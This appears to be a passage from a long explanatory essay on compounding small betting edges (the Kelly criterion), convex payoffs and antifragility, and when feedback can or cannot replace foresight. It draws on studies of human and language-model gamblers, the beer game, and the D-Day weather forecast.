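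Small differences in accuracy also compound. If one agent is right 55 per cent of the time and another 54 per cent, the first will typically be six times as rich as the second after 1,000 bets. The second could keep up by placing 56 per cent more bets in the same time, but only if enough bets are available. A Premier League season, for example, has only 380 matches, no matter how quickly an agent can analyse them.

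Kelly also proved that the gambler's growth, measured in doublings per bet, equals the number of bits of information the wire carries per bet. Knowing a result for certain provides one bit and doubles the gambler's money. A 55 per cent chance of being right provides about 0.007 bits. Repeated bets can therefore substitute for foresight, but it takes about 138 bets at 55 per cent to match one certain result.

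### Breiman's theorems and Samuelson's objection

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who also stake a fixed fraction, leaving open whether a strategy that changed over time could do better. In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman proved that no such strategy does better in the long run. If another strategy's expected growth falls further and further behind the Kelly gambler's, the ratio of the Kelly gambler's wealth to that strategy's wealth tends to infinity with probability one. Breiman also proved that maximising growth minimises the average time to reach a target sum, in the limit as the target becomes very large.

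The better stake size can take many bets to come out ahead reliably. In the example above, even after 1,000 bets on the same events, a gambler staking 10 per cent has about a 95 per cent chance of being ahead of one staking 20 per cent.

In a 1979 article, the economist Paul Samuelson objected that a strategy almost certain to finish ahead does not necessarily have the highest expected utility, the average of how much each outcome is worth to the person. Someone who values every pound equally should stake everything on each favourable bet, however many bets there are. A cautious person whose utility is −1/wealth would refuse an even chance of losing half their money, whatever the prize. With a 55 per cent chance of winning, that person should stake 5 per cent of their money, again regardless of the number of bets.

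Samuelson was right about this, and Kelly had partly anticipated him. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or rich. But he wrote that his use of logarithms had "nothing to do with" the value the gambler attached to money; it followed from the way repeated gains multiply. His rule gives the stake that leads to the most wealth, and a person may reasonably want something else.

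Kelly's question is the relevant one for the accumulation claim, because that claim is about how much an agent can gather. But his rule predicts how a typical gambler will do, not necessarily who will be richest. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each make their own series of 1,000 bets, staking 10 per cent of their money on each bet, and another 1,000 do the same but stake 20 per cent. The richest will probably be someone who staked too much and was lucky. A careful agent can therefore still end up with less than the luckiest of many reckless ones.

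### Why practitioners stake less

Gamblers don't know their edge exactly, and overestimating it does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a gambler uses the Kelly criterion to size even-money bets, and the true chance of winning is 55 per cent. If he believes it is 60 per cent, he will stake 20 per cent of his bankroll on each bet, and the bankroll will stop growing. If he believes it is 52.5 per cent, he will stake 5 per cent, and the bankroll will still grow at about three quarters of the maximum rate.

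Confirming that an edge is real takes many bets. After 400 bets, a 55 per cent win rate is two standard errors above an even score, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. By then a Kelly gambler's wealth has typically grown sevenfold. A smaller edge takes longer to confirm, but it also takes longer to profit from, so wealth has still grown about sevenfold by the time the edge is confirmed. The gambler must therefore stake a lot of money before having good evidence that the edge exists.

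Even a gambler who knows the edge will suffer heavy losses along the way. Staking the full Kelly amount carries nearly an even chance of falling to half the starting sum at some point, and staking half as much reduces that chance to about one in eight. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount in case his estimates were wrong. He also limited his bets because large ones moved the odds against him.

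This second limit eventually ends exponential growth. Suppose a gambler starts with £100 and cannot stake more than £1,000 without worsening the odds. At 55 per cent accuracy, wealth typically reaches £10,000 after about 920 bets, when the stake reaches its limit. After that the gambler gains £100 per bet on average, so going from £1 million to £2 million takes about 10,000 bets instead of the 138 it would take without the limit.

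Competitors can also shrink the edge. If they copy the gambler's method and the method's accuracy drops to 52.5 per cent, the best possible growth falls by three quarters. If the gambler doesn't notice and keeps staking 10 per cent, the bankroll stops growing.

Fees matter for the same reason. If a winning bet pays r pounds of profit for each pound staked, the best stake is p − (1 − p)/r. This formula also covers rare wins large enough to pay for many losses. With a bookmaker's margin of 5.3 per cent, a bet on a fair coin would pay about 90p per pound. A gambler who is right 55 per cent of the time would then need about 625 bets to double their money.

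The most dangerous mistake may be to treat related bets as independent. An agent that can place ten independent bets at once, each with a 55 per cent chance of winning, can sensibly stake about 9 per cent of its wealth on each. If all ten in fact depend on the same event, it has a 45 per cent chance of losing about 90 per cent of its wealth. Before 2008, many banks treated mortgages in different parts of the United States as largely separate risks, and then house prices fell across the country.

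### People betting on a biased coin

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) tested whether people bet sensible amounts when they know their edge. They gave 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for 30 minutes. They told the players that the coin would land heads 60 per cent of the time and that they could keep their winnings up to a limit. Players learned that the limit was $250 only when they placed a bet that could take them to it.

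Kelly's rule recommends staking 20 per cent on heads every time. According to Haghani and Dewey's simulations, anyone who consistently staked between 10 and 20 per cent had about a 95 per cent chance of reaching the limit. Only 21 per cent of the players reached it, and 28 per cent went bust. The average payout was $91.

The players staked a reasonable 15 per cent on average, but varied the amount erratically. Eighteen bet everything on a single flip, some increased their stakes after losses, and two thirds bet on tails at least once. Samuelson's objection could justify some of the large bets, since $25 was only a small part of most players' wealth, but not the bets on tails, which were less likely to win and paid no more than bets on heads.

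### Language models as gamblers

Some language models have made similar mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six small or older models on a simulated slot machine that kept a tenth of each bet on average, so the best stake was zero. When every bet was fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1 per cent of games. When they could choose bets from $5 to $100, the rate ranged from 5 to 72 per cent, depending on the model.

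A further experiment with one of these models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, traced the bankruptcies to the freedom to change stakes between rounds. The model went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games when it had to keep its initial stake, but in 85 per cent when it could choose again every round. Here a closed-loop policy did far worse than a fixed one. Each spin of a slot machine is independent of the last, so the model was responding to noise.

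Some tests reward overbetting. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) includes a task that counts always staking 95 per cent, the highest amount allowed, as optimal because it maximises the average score. A player who did this repeatedly with a 60 per cent chance of winning would typically lose more than half their score per bet.

*KellyBench* tests whether models can find an edge as well as size their bets sensibly. Grady and colleagues had five models bet on a simulation of the 2023–24 Premier League season five times each, using past data and real odds. All five lost money on average, with average losses ranging from 8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 90 per cent for Kimi K2.5. Six of the 25 runs ended with no money left.

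The models lost money mainly because their forecasts were worse than the bookmakers', so no staking rule could have made their bankrolls grow. Poor staking added to the losses. In seven runs, the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes and never used it. Kimi K2.5 accidentally put 98 per cent of its remaining money on one match. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked out that it had no edge and cut its bets to pennies, which is close to what Kelly's rule recommends. A human with two years' experience of football modelling made 5.1 per cent, but on only 39 bets, too few to rule out luck.

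Models also lost money in real markets early in 2026. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. After 57 days the models had lost between 16 and 31 per cent. They could put no more than 15 per cent of their account into any one market, but limiting stakes cannot make up for the lack of an edge.

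Some newer models do have an advantage over the market. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, compared forecasts from 18 versions of leading models with market prices and found that five were significantly more accurate. They then simulated several ways of betting on these forecasts. One method divided a fixed budget among the bets in proportion to the gap between the model's probability and the market's. It returned 29 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 27 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

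Many of the models lost all their money under full Kelly staking, because it treated every disagreement with the market as a real edge. The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of Kelly's rule, since the version tested could borrow to stake more than the gambler's entire wealth, which the rule never recommends for a simple bet. It also reinvested after each bet, while the rival method could not run out of money partway through.

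The simulation assumed that bets did not move prices. In a small live test, Google's Gemini 3 turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, although it won only 50.9 per cent of its trades. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24 per cent instead of 80. The test shows that the method can remain profitable after real fees and spreads, but it provides little evidence of what would happen with $200 million.

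### Many small contests or one large one

An agent with a 55 per cent chance of winning each contest has a 61 per cent chance of winning a best-of-seven series and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,000 contests. The power a small advantage brings therefore depends heavily on how many separate contests decide the outcome.

Compounding works best when the agent can reinvest its winnings and make many nearly independent bets that are small relative to its wealth and settle quickly. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His wealth can grow only linearly, so he should place each dollar on the bet with the highest average profit.

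Insurance, securities trading and online advertising come fairly close to these conditions, as does some research in which a laboratory can run thousands of experiments and use each improvement in the next one. AI agents that can run experiments cheaply may be able to compound small advantages in such research, as long as the agents improve at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find.

Wars, elections and company mergers are much less like a series of small, repeated bets. They involve many small decisions, but a few large ones can outweigh all the rest, as Germany's submarine campaign outweighed its local victories in the First World War. Likewise, a firm that has compounded small gains for decades can lose everything on one takeover.

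Opponents can also influence how many contests take place. A side that loses 55 per cent of the time has almost no chance of winning most of 1,000 contests, but a 45 per cent chance of winning a single one. It can refuse to keep playing, as bookmakers do when they turn away customers who win too often, or it can try to force a single decisive battle.

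## Payoffs that gain from volatility, and trial and error

The gambler in Kelly's theory profits by being right slightly more often than the odds imply. Someone who is usually wrong can also profit, as long as their rare successes earn more than their failures lose. Many investors and founders rely on this asymmetry more than on forecasts, and the writer and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb built a general theory around it.

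### Convex payoffs

A payoff is convex if its graph bends upwards, so that each improvement in conditions adds more than the last. Suppose the payoff is x². If x is 10, the payoff is 100. If x is equally likely to be 8 or 12, its average is still 10, but the payoff is either 64 or 144, for an average of 104. The average payoff is higher because a rise in x from 10 to 12 adds 44, while a fall from 10 to 8 subtracts only 36.

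Jensen's inequality is the general rule. For any convex payoff f,

E[f(x)] ≥ f(E[x]),

where E is again the average. To see how much the spread adds, write m for the average of x. Near m, a smooth payoff is roughly

f(m) + f′(m)(x − m) + ½f″(m)(x − m)²,

where f′ is the slope and f″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Averaging removes the middle term, because deviations above and below m cancel. The average of (x − m)² is the variance, so

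E[f(x)] ≈ f(m) + ½f″(m) × variance.

In the example, the curvature is 2 and the variance is 4, so the spread adds 4. The approximation is poor for payoffs with a sharp corner, such as a firm's option to build a factory or walk away, but the inequality still holds.

A concave payoff bends the other way, so volatility lowers its average. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady (2012) give the example of a coffee cup, which is damaged more by one hard knock than by many light ones with the same total force. They argue that anything that has lasted must respond to harm this way. If injury were proportional to height, about 9,000 hops of one millimetre would hurt a person as much as a fall from thirty feet, and walking around a living room would be fatal within hours.

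### Fragile, robust and antifragile

Taleb and Douady define fragility by how quickly extreme losses grow when conditions become more variable. Let s be the average shortfall below a central value, counting better outcomes as zero, and let ξ be the same average counting only outcomes beyond a much worse threshold. Fragility is the rate at which ξ rises with s.

A small error in estimating ordinary variation can cause a large error in estimating extreme losses. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a bell curve around zero, and the bank sets the threshold at a loss of three standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than the bank estimated, ξ is 2.4 times as large as the bank expected.

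Something is robust if its fragility stays below a chosen limit at the threshold and at every worse threshold. It is antifragile if it is robust against bad outcomes and also gains from greater spread among good ones. A payoff with large possible losses is therefore not antifragile, however large its possible gains.

Testing for fragility does not require predicting a shock. If a bank would lose £1 million when share prices fell by 5 per cent and £5 million when they fell by 10 per cent, its losses grow faster than the fall in prices, so it is fragile to a crash regardless of how likely a crash is. Taleb and Douady compare this test to measuring a child with an inaccurate ruler, which gives the wrong height but can still show that the child is growing.

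### Ten cheap trials

Taleb's best-known advice for limiting losses while keeping the chance of large gains is the barbell, which *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes as familiar to traders. The investor keeps most of the money in very safe holdings, puts the rest into a few small, long-odds bets, and avoids medium-risk investments.

Suppose an investor with £100 keeps £90 in safe bonds and spends £10 on ten independent trials. Each costs £1 and has a one-in-ten chance of paying £15. On average the trials bring in £15, for a profit of £5, and the investor doesn't need to know which trial will succeed. The chance that none succeeds is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, in which case the investor still has £90 plus interest.

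But if the prize is £9 instead of £15, the ten trials lose £1 on average, even though the payoff is still convex, like that of a lottery ticket. Someone with a convex payoff doesn't have to forecast which trial will succeed, but still has to judge whether the price is fair.

That judgement, like a gambler's edge, takes many trials to check. If each trial costs £1 and a success pays £15, the trials break even when one in 15 succeeds. If the true rate is one in ten, it takes about 320 trials before the observed rate can be expected to exceed the break-even rate by two standard errors. An investor learns little from ten failures in a row, which happen 35 per cent of the time if the success rate is one in ten and 60 per cent of the time if it is one in 20.

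Feedback can make a losing set of trials profitable. Suppose the ten trials are ten designs for one product, so that only the first success earns the £15. Running them all at once loses about 23p on average. Running them one at a time and stopping after the first success takes an average of 6.5 trials and makes an average profit of £3.26. Trial and error has this advantage over placing many bets at once, although it takes longer.

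Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, give a mathematical argument for the barbell. They consider investors who must limit their extreme losses but know little else about their future returns. They look for the distribution of returns with the highest entropy that respects this limit, meaning the one with the fewest assumptions about what will happen. The result is a barbell. This is a cautious way to represent ignorance, but it doesn't show that a barbell earns more than other portfolios. Whether it does again depends on what the risky bets cost.

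### The price of crash insurance

Convexity has a price in financial markets. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and usually expires worthless, but it pays a great deal in a crash. Sellers charge more when they expect larger swings, so buyers profit only if the market moves more than the option's price already reflects.

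The S&P 500 fell by 34 per cent between 19 February and 23 March 2020. The *Financial Times* reported that Universa, a fund that Taleb advises, had returned more than 4,000 per cent that year. Taleb attacked two reports by the investment firm AQR that had questioned hedges against such crashes, and Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020), which recounts the dispute, sided with him. AQR's *Portfolio Protection?* (2020) warned that the strategies that gain most in a crash probably lose most or all of their capital in good times, "perhaps many times over".

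A hedge that returns 4,000 per cent in a crash can still lose money over time. Suppose it pays 41 times its cost in a crash and nothing otherwise. An investor who buys it once a year breaks even if crashes come once every 41 years, but one who has to renew it every month at the same cost breaks even only if they come about every three and a half years.

AQR and Universa also tested different strategies. According to AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612 % return*, AQR studied baskets of put options, while Universa recommends holding a hedge alongside shares. Universa told its investors that its recommended mix had beaten the S&P 500 since March 2008.

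This distinction matters because insurance that loses money on average can still make wealth grow faster. Suppose a portfolio gains 10 per cent in nine years out of ten and loses half its value in the other. It typically grows by 1.7 per cent a year. If the owner pays £5 a year per £100 invested for insurance that pays £40 after a crash, the insurance loses £1 a year on average, but typical growth rises to 2.8 per cent because the owner has more money left after a crash. At a premium of £6, growth is only 1.8 per cent, about what the owner could get by keeping a fifth of the money in cash instead.

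A simple mix of shares and cash is therefore a fairer comparison than shares alone. AQR's *Rebuffed* makes this comparison for funds that use options, from January 2020 to January 2025. The largest fall from a peak was smaller than the stock market's for 86 per cent of the funds, but larger than the mix's for 81 per cent. Only 14 per cent earned more than the mix. These results are weak evidence about crash insurance in particular, because the sample includes funds that sell options for income.

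Patrick Kazley's October 2025 study for One River Asset Management is more favourable to put options. Alpha Architect's *The Long Volatility Premium* explains that puts look expensive partly because analysts compare a portfolio of shares and puts with one of shares alone. A put gains when the market falls, so it includes a bet against shares, which tend to rise. Kazley added enough shares to cancel that bet before measuring the return. His returns are hypothetical, and Dubach, in *Long Volatility Premium*, argues that such historical simulations cannot establish what hedges are worth unless they include realistic trading costs.

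Investors can also protect themselves with feedback. Trend-following funds buy what has risen and sell what has fallen, so they respond to a decline after it has begun. In *Tail Risk Hedging*, AQR, which sells such funds, prefers them to puts. Dubach reports that puts tend to do better in sudden crashes and trend-following in long declines. Feedback lag would explain this pattern, since a fund that needs weeks to detect a trend cannot avoid losses in a fall that lasts days.

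Crash insurance may be underpriced for some companies. *Does the Options Market Underreact to Firms' Left-Tail Risk?* ranks companies each month by their risk of extreme losses and measures the return on insuring against a fall in each one's shares. Insurance on the riskiest companies did not return less than insurance on the others, although in theory it should, because cautious investors would pay extra for it. But a buyer still needs some forecasting to identify the riskiest companies.

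### Controlling instead of predicting

A founder can sometimes change the odds, unlike an option buyer, who has to accept the market's. The management scholar Saras Sarasvathy studied experienced entrepreneurs who had built large, lasting companies and found that they avoided relying on predictions. She called their way of thinking effectuation, and its central idea is that people don't need to predict what they can control.

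Effectual founders begin with who they are, what they know and whom they know, and ask what they could make with it. They risk only what they can afford to lose, rather than calculating an expected return. They work with partners who commit something early, and let those partners help choose the goal. They also make use of surprises. Such a founder might choose a customer who will pay half the cost of new equipment over a potentially larger customer who promises nothing. The limit on losses gives the venture a convex payoff, and the early commitments raise its chance of success.

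In *Prediction and control under uncertainty*, Wiltbank, Read and colleagues (2009) tested the idea on angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into young companies. They surveyed 121 American angels who had together made 1,038 investments, of which 414 had ended in a sale or closure. The angels imagined having invented a headset to replace the computer mouse, then rated how much they agreed with possible next steps. Some steps relied on prediction, such as studying expert market forecasts, and others on control, such as getting support from people they knew.

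Angel investors who favoured control had significantly fewer losing investments, but not significantly fewer "homeruns", investments that returned more than 100 per cent a year. Those who favoured prediction made larger investments but did not have more failures or more homeruns, although the researchers had expected both. The researchers had also expected the control group to make smaller investments, but it did not.

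The result is encouraging for effectuation but fragile. Only 23 per cent of the people sent the survey responded, and the analysis of outcomes covers just 70 investors. Past success may also have made some angels feel more in control. The analysis adjusts for how many investments each angel had made, but not for how many had ended. An angel whose companies took longer to close would therefore have fewer recorded losses so far.

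Counting losses can also mislead when payoffs are convex. In figures Wiltbank has presented, 10 per cent of angels' exits produced 90 per cent of the cash. An approach that avoided several failures but missed one great success could leave an investor much poorer. The study's estimate for homeruns was also negative, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Acting on a sense of control can make people respond strongly to recent results. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Prediction- and Control-Based Strategies in Entrepreneurship*, people who used control methods were more likely than those who used predictive ones to accept an uncertain bet after a good outcome, and less likely to after a bad one. This makes sense only if past outcomes help predict the next one and aren't just luck.

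### Teaching founders to test theories

Randomised trials avoid some of the angel study's problems. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four trials covering 759 mostly young firms in Italy and Britain. All the founders learned the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and experiments. The researchers taught a randomly chosen half to work like scientists, by stating a theory of why their business would succeed, deriving predictions from it and testing them. The other half could use the tools as they liked.

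One London founder in the first group sold consumer electronics. He theorised that his customers knew little about technology and only wanted to solve a particular problem. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices. They sold much better than the cards he advertised in the usual way, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

The table shows the estimated effects of the training. A pivot is a major change to a firm's customers or to what it offers them.

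| Trial | Firms | Chance of abandoning the project (percentage points) | Pivots per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | +0.26 | +€10,800 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | +0.01 | +€1,500 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | −0.47 | +€3,300 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | −0.04 | +€12,200 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 | −0.05 | +€7,000 |

The clearest effect was that trained founders abandoned more projects, and did so about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. In the first trial, training also led to more pivots, but the later trials did not confirm this. In the combined data, trained founders were more likely to pivot exactly once and less likely to pivot more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that having a theory helped the trained founders try their best ideas first and made them more doubtful about the rest.

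The effect on revenue is less certain. Many firms earned nothing, while one earned almost €1.5 million. With so much variation, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a standard error of about €6,000, nearly as large as the effect. The researchers report a more precise estimate because they calculate the uncertainty from groups of firms that shared an instructor, a method that can be unreliable when there are few groups. They followed the firms for at most 16 months, and for only nine months in London, so they could not tell how many abandoned projects would eventually have succeeded.

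A trial in Tanzania examined whether entrepreneurs do better when a theory guides their trial and error. Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2024), in *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*, randomly assigned 151 agricultural entrepreneurs to training in either testing their assumptions quickly and often, or developing a theory first and using it to choose the tests. About a tenth of each group abandoned their projects, but the theory group earned more revenue and profit over the following months. Its members also more often changed their basic idea and their day-to-day operations together.

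That comparison excludes four businesses with sales about 60 times the average of the others. Three of them were in the theory group. Excluding them prevents a few cases from determining the result, but in a field where a few successes earn most of the money, those cases may matter most.

The trials suggest that founders do better at trial and error when they make explicit predictions that they can test soon. This supports short-range prediction more than long-range planning or doing without forecasts. Spina (2025), who helped run the founder trials, writes in *Rapid or Right?* that the benefit depends on the problem and on how far the firm has developed.

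### Objections to antifragility

Critics complain that antifragility is too vague to guide decisions. Taleb and Douady list 15 kinds of disorder that can affect a system, including volatility, error, time and the unknown, and something that gains from one need not gain from another. A muscle grows stronger with exercise but tears under too heavy a load. The mathematical definition partly addresses this complaint because its users must name the source of stress and the threshold. It also means nothing is antifragile in general, just as Alderson and Doyle define robustness only for particular disturbances. The definition concerns the shape of a payoff, so an overpriced lottery ticket can satisfy it.

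Another objection is that people mistake survival for strength. If a recession closes the weakest third of a country's firms, the average survivor is stronger than the average firm was before, even if no firm has improved. Luck can create the same impression. If 1,000 investment funds each have a one-in-ten chance of collapsing every year, about 350 will still be open after ten years, and they will be as fragile as the ones that failed. A defender can reply that Taleb and Douady's test doesn't rely on track records, because it estimates how losses would grow under greater stress. This is a good answer for a bank whose holdings an examiner can inspect, but it is harder to apply to a city or a culture, where nobody can calculate the losses in advance.

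The most serious objection is that a group can gain from volatility at its members' expense. Taleb and Douady call natural selection antifragile because a volatile environment eliminates species that depend on particular conditions, but the eliminated species gain nothing. Suppose ten founders each stake their savings on one of the £1 trials with a £15 prize. The group makes £5 on average, but each founder has a 90 per cent chance of losing their savings.

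Some payoffs are convex only because someone else covers the losses. A bank's shareholders keep the profits in good years and can lose no more than their investment in a crisis, when depositors or taxpayers may have to pay the rest. Taleb agrees that this is wrong, and argues in *Skin in the Game* (2018) that people who take risks should bear the consequences. But that rule does not change the ten founders' situation. An investor who owned a share of all ten ventures and paid each founder a salary could protect them from ruin, though the founders would have to give up part of the prize.

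## Where foresight cannot be replaced: irreversible, slow and one-shot decisions

An investor who backs ten founders still has money after most of their ventures have failed. Trial and error always depends on someone surviving each failure, noticing it and correcting it before it becomes permanent.

### How much time there is to correct an error

Suppose an error starts at size d, grows at a rate r, and becomes permanent when it reaches size D. It gets there after a time of

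ln(D/d)/r.

Correction works only if people can notice the error, and their response can take effect, in less time than that.

Suppose that hospital admissions in an epidemic double every three days and that hospitals can admit at most 1,000 patients a day. A lockdown takes 14 days to affect admissions, because people already infected continue to fall ill. In that time, admissions grow by a factor of 2^(14/3), or about 25. A government that locks down at 10 admissions a day has about 20 days before the hospitals are full, so the lockdown takes effect with about six days to spare. A government that waits until there are 40 a day has just under 14 days, which is too late, even though only 4 per cent of capacity is in use when it acts.

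| Doubling time | Growth during a 7-day lag | 14-day lag | 28-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5-fold | 25-fold | 645-fold |
| 7 days | 2-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |

This growth during the lag also limits anyone balancing a stick. The formula also gives the prediction horizon, if d is the error in a measurement and D is the error at which a forecast becomes useless. Exponential growth therefore limits forecasting and correction in the same way, except that a timely correction makes the error small again. When the lag is too long for timely correction, people have to act on a forecast that covers the lag. The government in the example needs a 14-day forecast, which it can get by assuming that admissions will keep doubling.

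### Late deliveries and distant fires

Lags can cause expensive mistakes even when no single error is fatal. In the beer game, a teaching exercise from MIT, four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a brewery's supply chain. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Holding a case costs 50 cents a week, and owing one to a customer costs a dollar a week. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then on. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players are not allowed to communicate.

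*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed 11 beer distribution games with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. The average team's costs were $2,028, while a simple ordering rule using the same information would have cost $204. Customers' orders only doubled, but the factory's weekly orders rose from four cases to an average peak of 32. Players built up large backlogs, ordered heavily, and were then left with far too much stock.

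Their main mistake was to take account of only about a third, on average, of the beer already on its way. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. One factory manager ordered two thirds of the shortfall every week for three weeks before any of it arrived, which added up to about twice what was needed. Another manager, who faced even larger swings in the distributor's orders, counted all the beer on its way and smoothed out some of the swings.

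Most players blamed the customers. When asked to sketch what customers had bought, they typically drew a surge followed by a collapse, and many thought that better forecasts would have helped. But Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the swings persist even when all the players know the probabilities of different levels of demand. The best version of Sterman's rule kept a fixed estimate of demand and corrected for any difference from actual demand by tracking the beer in stock and on order.

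The tenfold gap in cost probably overstates what a sensible player could have saved, because Sterman chose the rule's settings by simulating this particular pattern of demand. On the other hand, he had to discard games with bookkeeping errors, which tended to be the most expensive. Either way, feedback control can cope with a lag of several weeks if the person making the decisions keeps track of the actions they have already taken.

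People handle a delay better when they can see it happening. Brehmer and Elg's *Heuristics in dynamic decision making* distinguishes the wait before a system starts to respond (dead time), the time an action takes to have its effect (the time constant), and the wait before the decision-maker hears about it (information delay). In simulated forest fires, players could see their firefighting units crossing the map, and they learned to respond quickly with many units. They had much more trouble with dead time and late reports, which they had to infer.

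In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder report an experiment in which ten students did not learn to calculate how many units each fire needed, even though the delays were visible. Nearby fires needed one unit and distant fires needed four, but the students sent 3.2 and 4.2 on average. Sending three units where one would do leaves fewer for the next fire. The students also moved their units into better positions before any fire had started, and students in a second experiment who were not allowed to do this performed worse. Many American cities place fire stations on the same principle, so that a crew can reach any house within a set number of minutes. Positioning crews in advance shortens the delay for every fire without the need to predict any of them.

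### Decisions that nobody can undo

The British scholar David Collingridge described a slower version of the epidemic problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. If use of a technology doubles every two years and its harms take 20 years to appear, people will by then have about a thousand times as much of it to replace.

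Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and carmakers designed engines that relied on it. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Some doctors had warned about lead from the beginning, so ignorance was not the whole problem. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct rather than relying on better forecasting. This means giving something up now for option value, the benefit of being able to change course later.

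Scientists can sometimes use theory to predict harm before it is visible. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the gases. Governments could act quickly partly because scientists already understood how the gases damaged ozone.

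Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Permanent lock-in would be similar, since a dictatorship secure against every rival and revolt, for example, might leave nobody able to change course. Experience is a poor guide to such risks. A catastrophe with a 3 per cent chance of happening each year would still have a 5 per cent chance of not happening in a century, and people can only look back on a past they survived.

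Small risks also add up. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war. If the years are independent, the chance reaches 63 per cent over a century, and war becomes almost certain over a long enough period. If the annual risk instead halved every 20 years, the chance of war ever happening would be about 25 per cent. A society can therefore steer towards lower risk, but it has to learn from near misses and theory because it cannot learn from the catastrophe.

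Waiting does not always preserve options. A government that delays protecting a species while it gathers evidence may lose the species.

### The D-Day forecast

The Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944 needed tolerable wind, waves and cloud on one morning. General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, had planned to land on 5 June. On the evening of 3 June, two of his three teams of forecasters predicted weather too bad for a landing. He provisionally postponed the invasion and confirmed the decision early on 4 June, when the sky over southern England was still fine. At dawn on 5 June, gale-force winds were driving large waves onto the beaches.

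A D-Day commander who relied only on current observations would have sailed. By the time the gale was visible, thousands of ships would have been at sea, with no good way to correct the mistake. According to *The D-Day landing of June 1944* (Welker, Bieli and colleagues, 2014), the forecasters had to give at least two days' notice. By the evening of 4 June, two of the forecasting teams expected a break in the weather, and the troops landed on 6 June.

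The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) later reran the forecasts with a modern computer model and the observations it had from 1944. According to ECMWF's *D-Day Analyses* (2014), a forecast made 60 hours ahead would have supported the postponement, but one made 84 hours ahead would not. These forecasts had an advantage because the method used observations made up to nine hours after each forecast's nominal start.

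If Eisenhower had missed the break, he would have had to wait almost two weeks for the next suitable tides. On 17 June the forecasters agreed that the weather would be calm, but the storm of 19 to 22 June destroyed one of the artificial harbours the Allies had built off the beaches. An invasion that relied on that forecast would probably have been a disaster.

For D-Day, Eisenhower needed a weather forecast that reached as far as the point where the fleet could no longer turn back, not one for a month ahead. He kept some flexibility by postponing the landings for one day and deciding again, but neither flexibility nor feedback could replace a forecast for the day of the landings.

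Foresight is easiest to trust when a one-shot decision depends on a kind of event that happens often. The D-Day invasion was a one-shot decision, but it depended on the weather, which the Allied forecasters had predicted every day, finding out the next day whether they were right. They also had far more observations than the Germans, who had almost none from Britain and its surrounding waters, according to the Met Office's *D-Day*.

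Such practice can also extend the forecasting horizon. According to the AEA, a five-day weather forecast is now as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980. This helps a great deal in planning a landing, but gaining those four days took four decades.

### Forecasting over months and over decades

AI systems have recently become about as good as expert humans at forecasting events a few months ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 94 per cent of the time. This implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could be ahead by as much as six. Humans still took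 the top four places in the individual ranking.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this test compares new models' forecasts with those humans made in 2024. The objection does not apply to Wilson's result, because the professionals and the AI systems competed in the same season.

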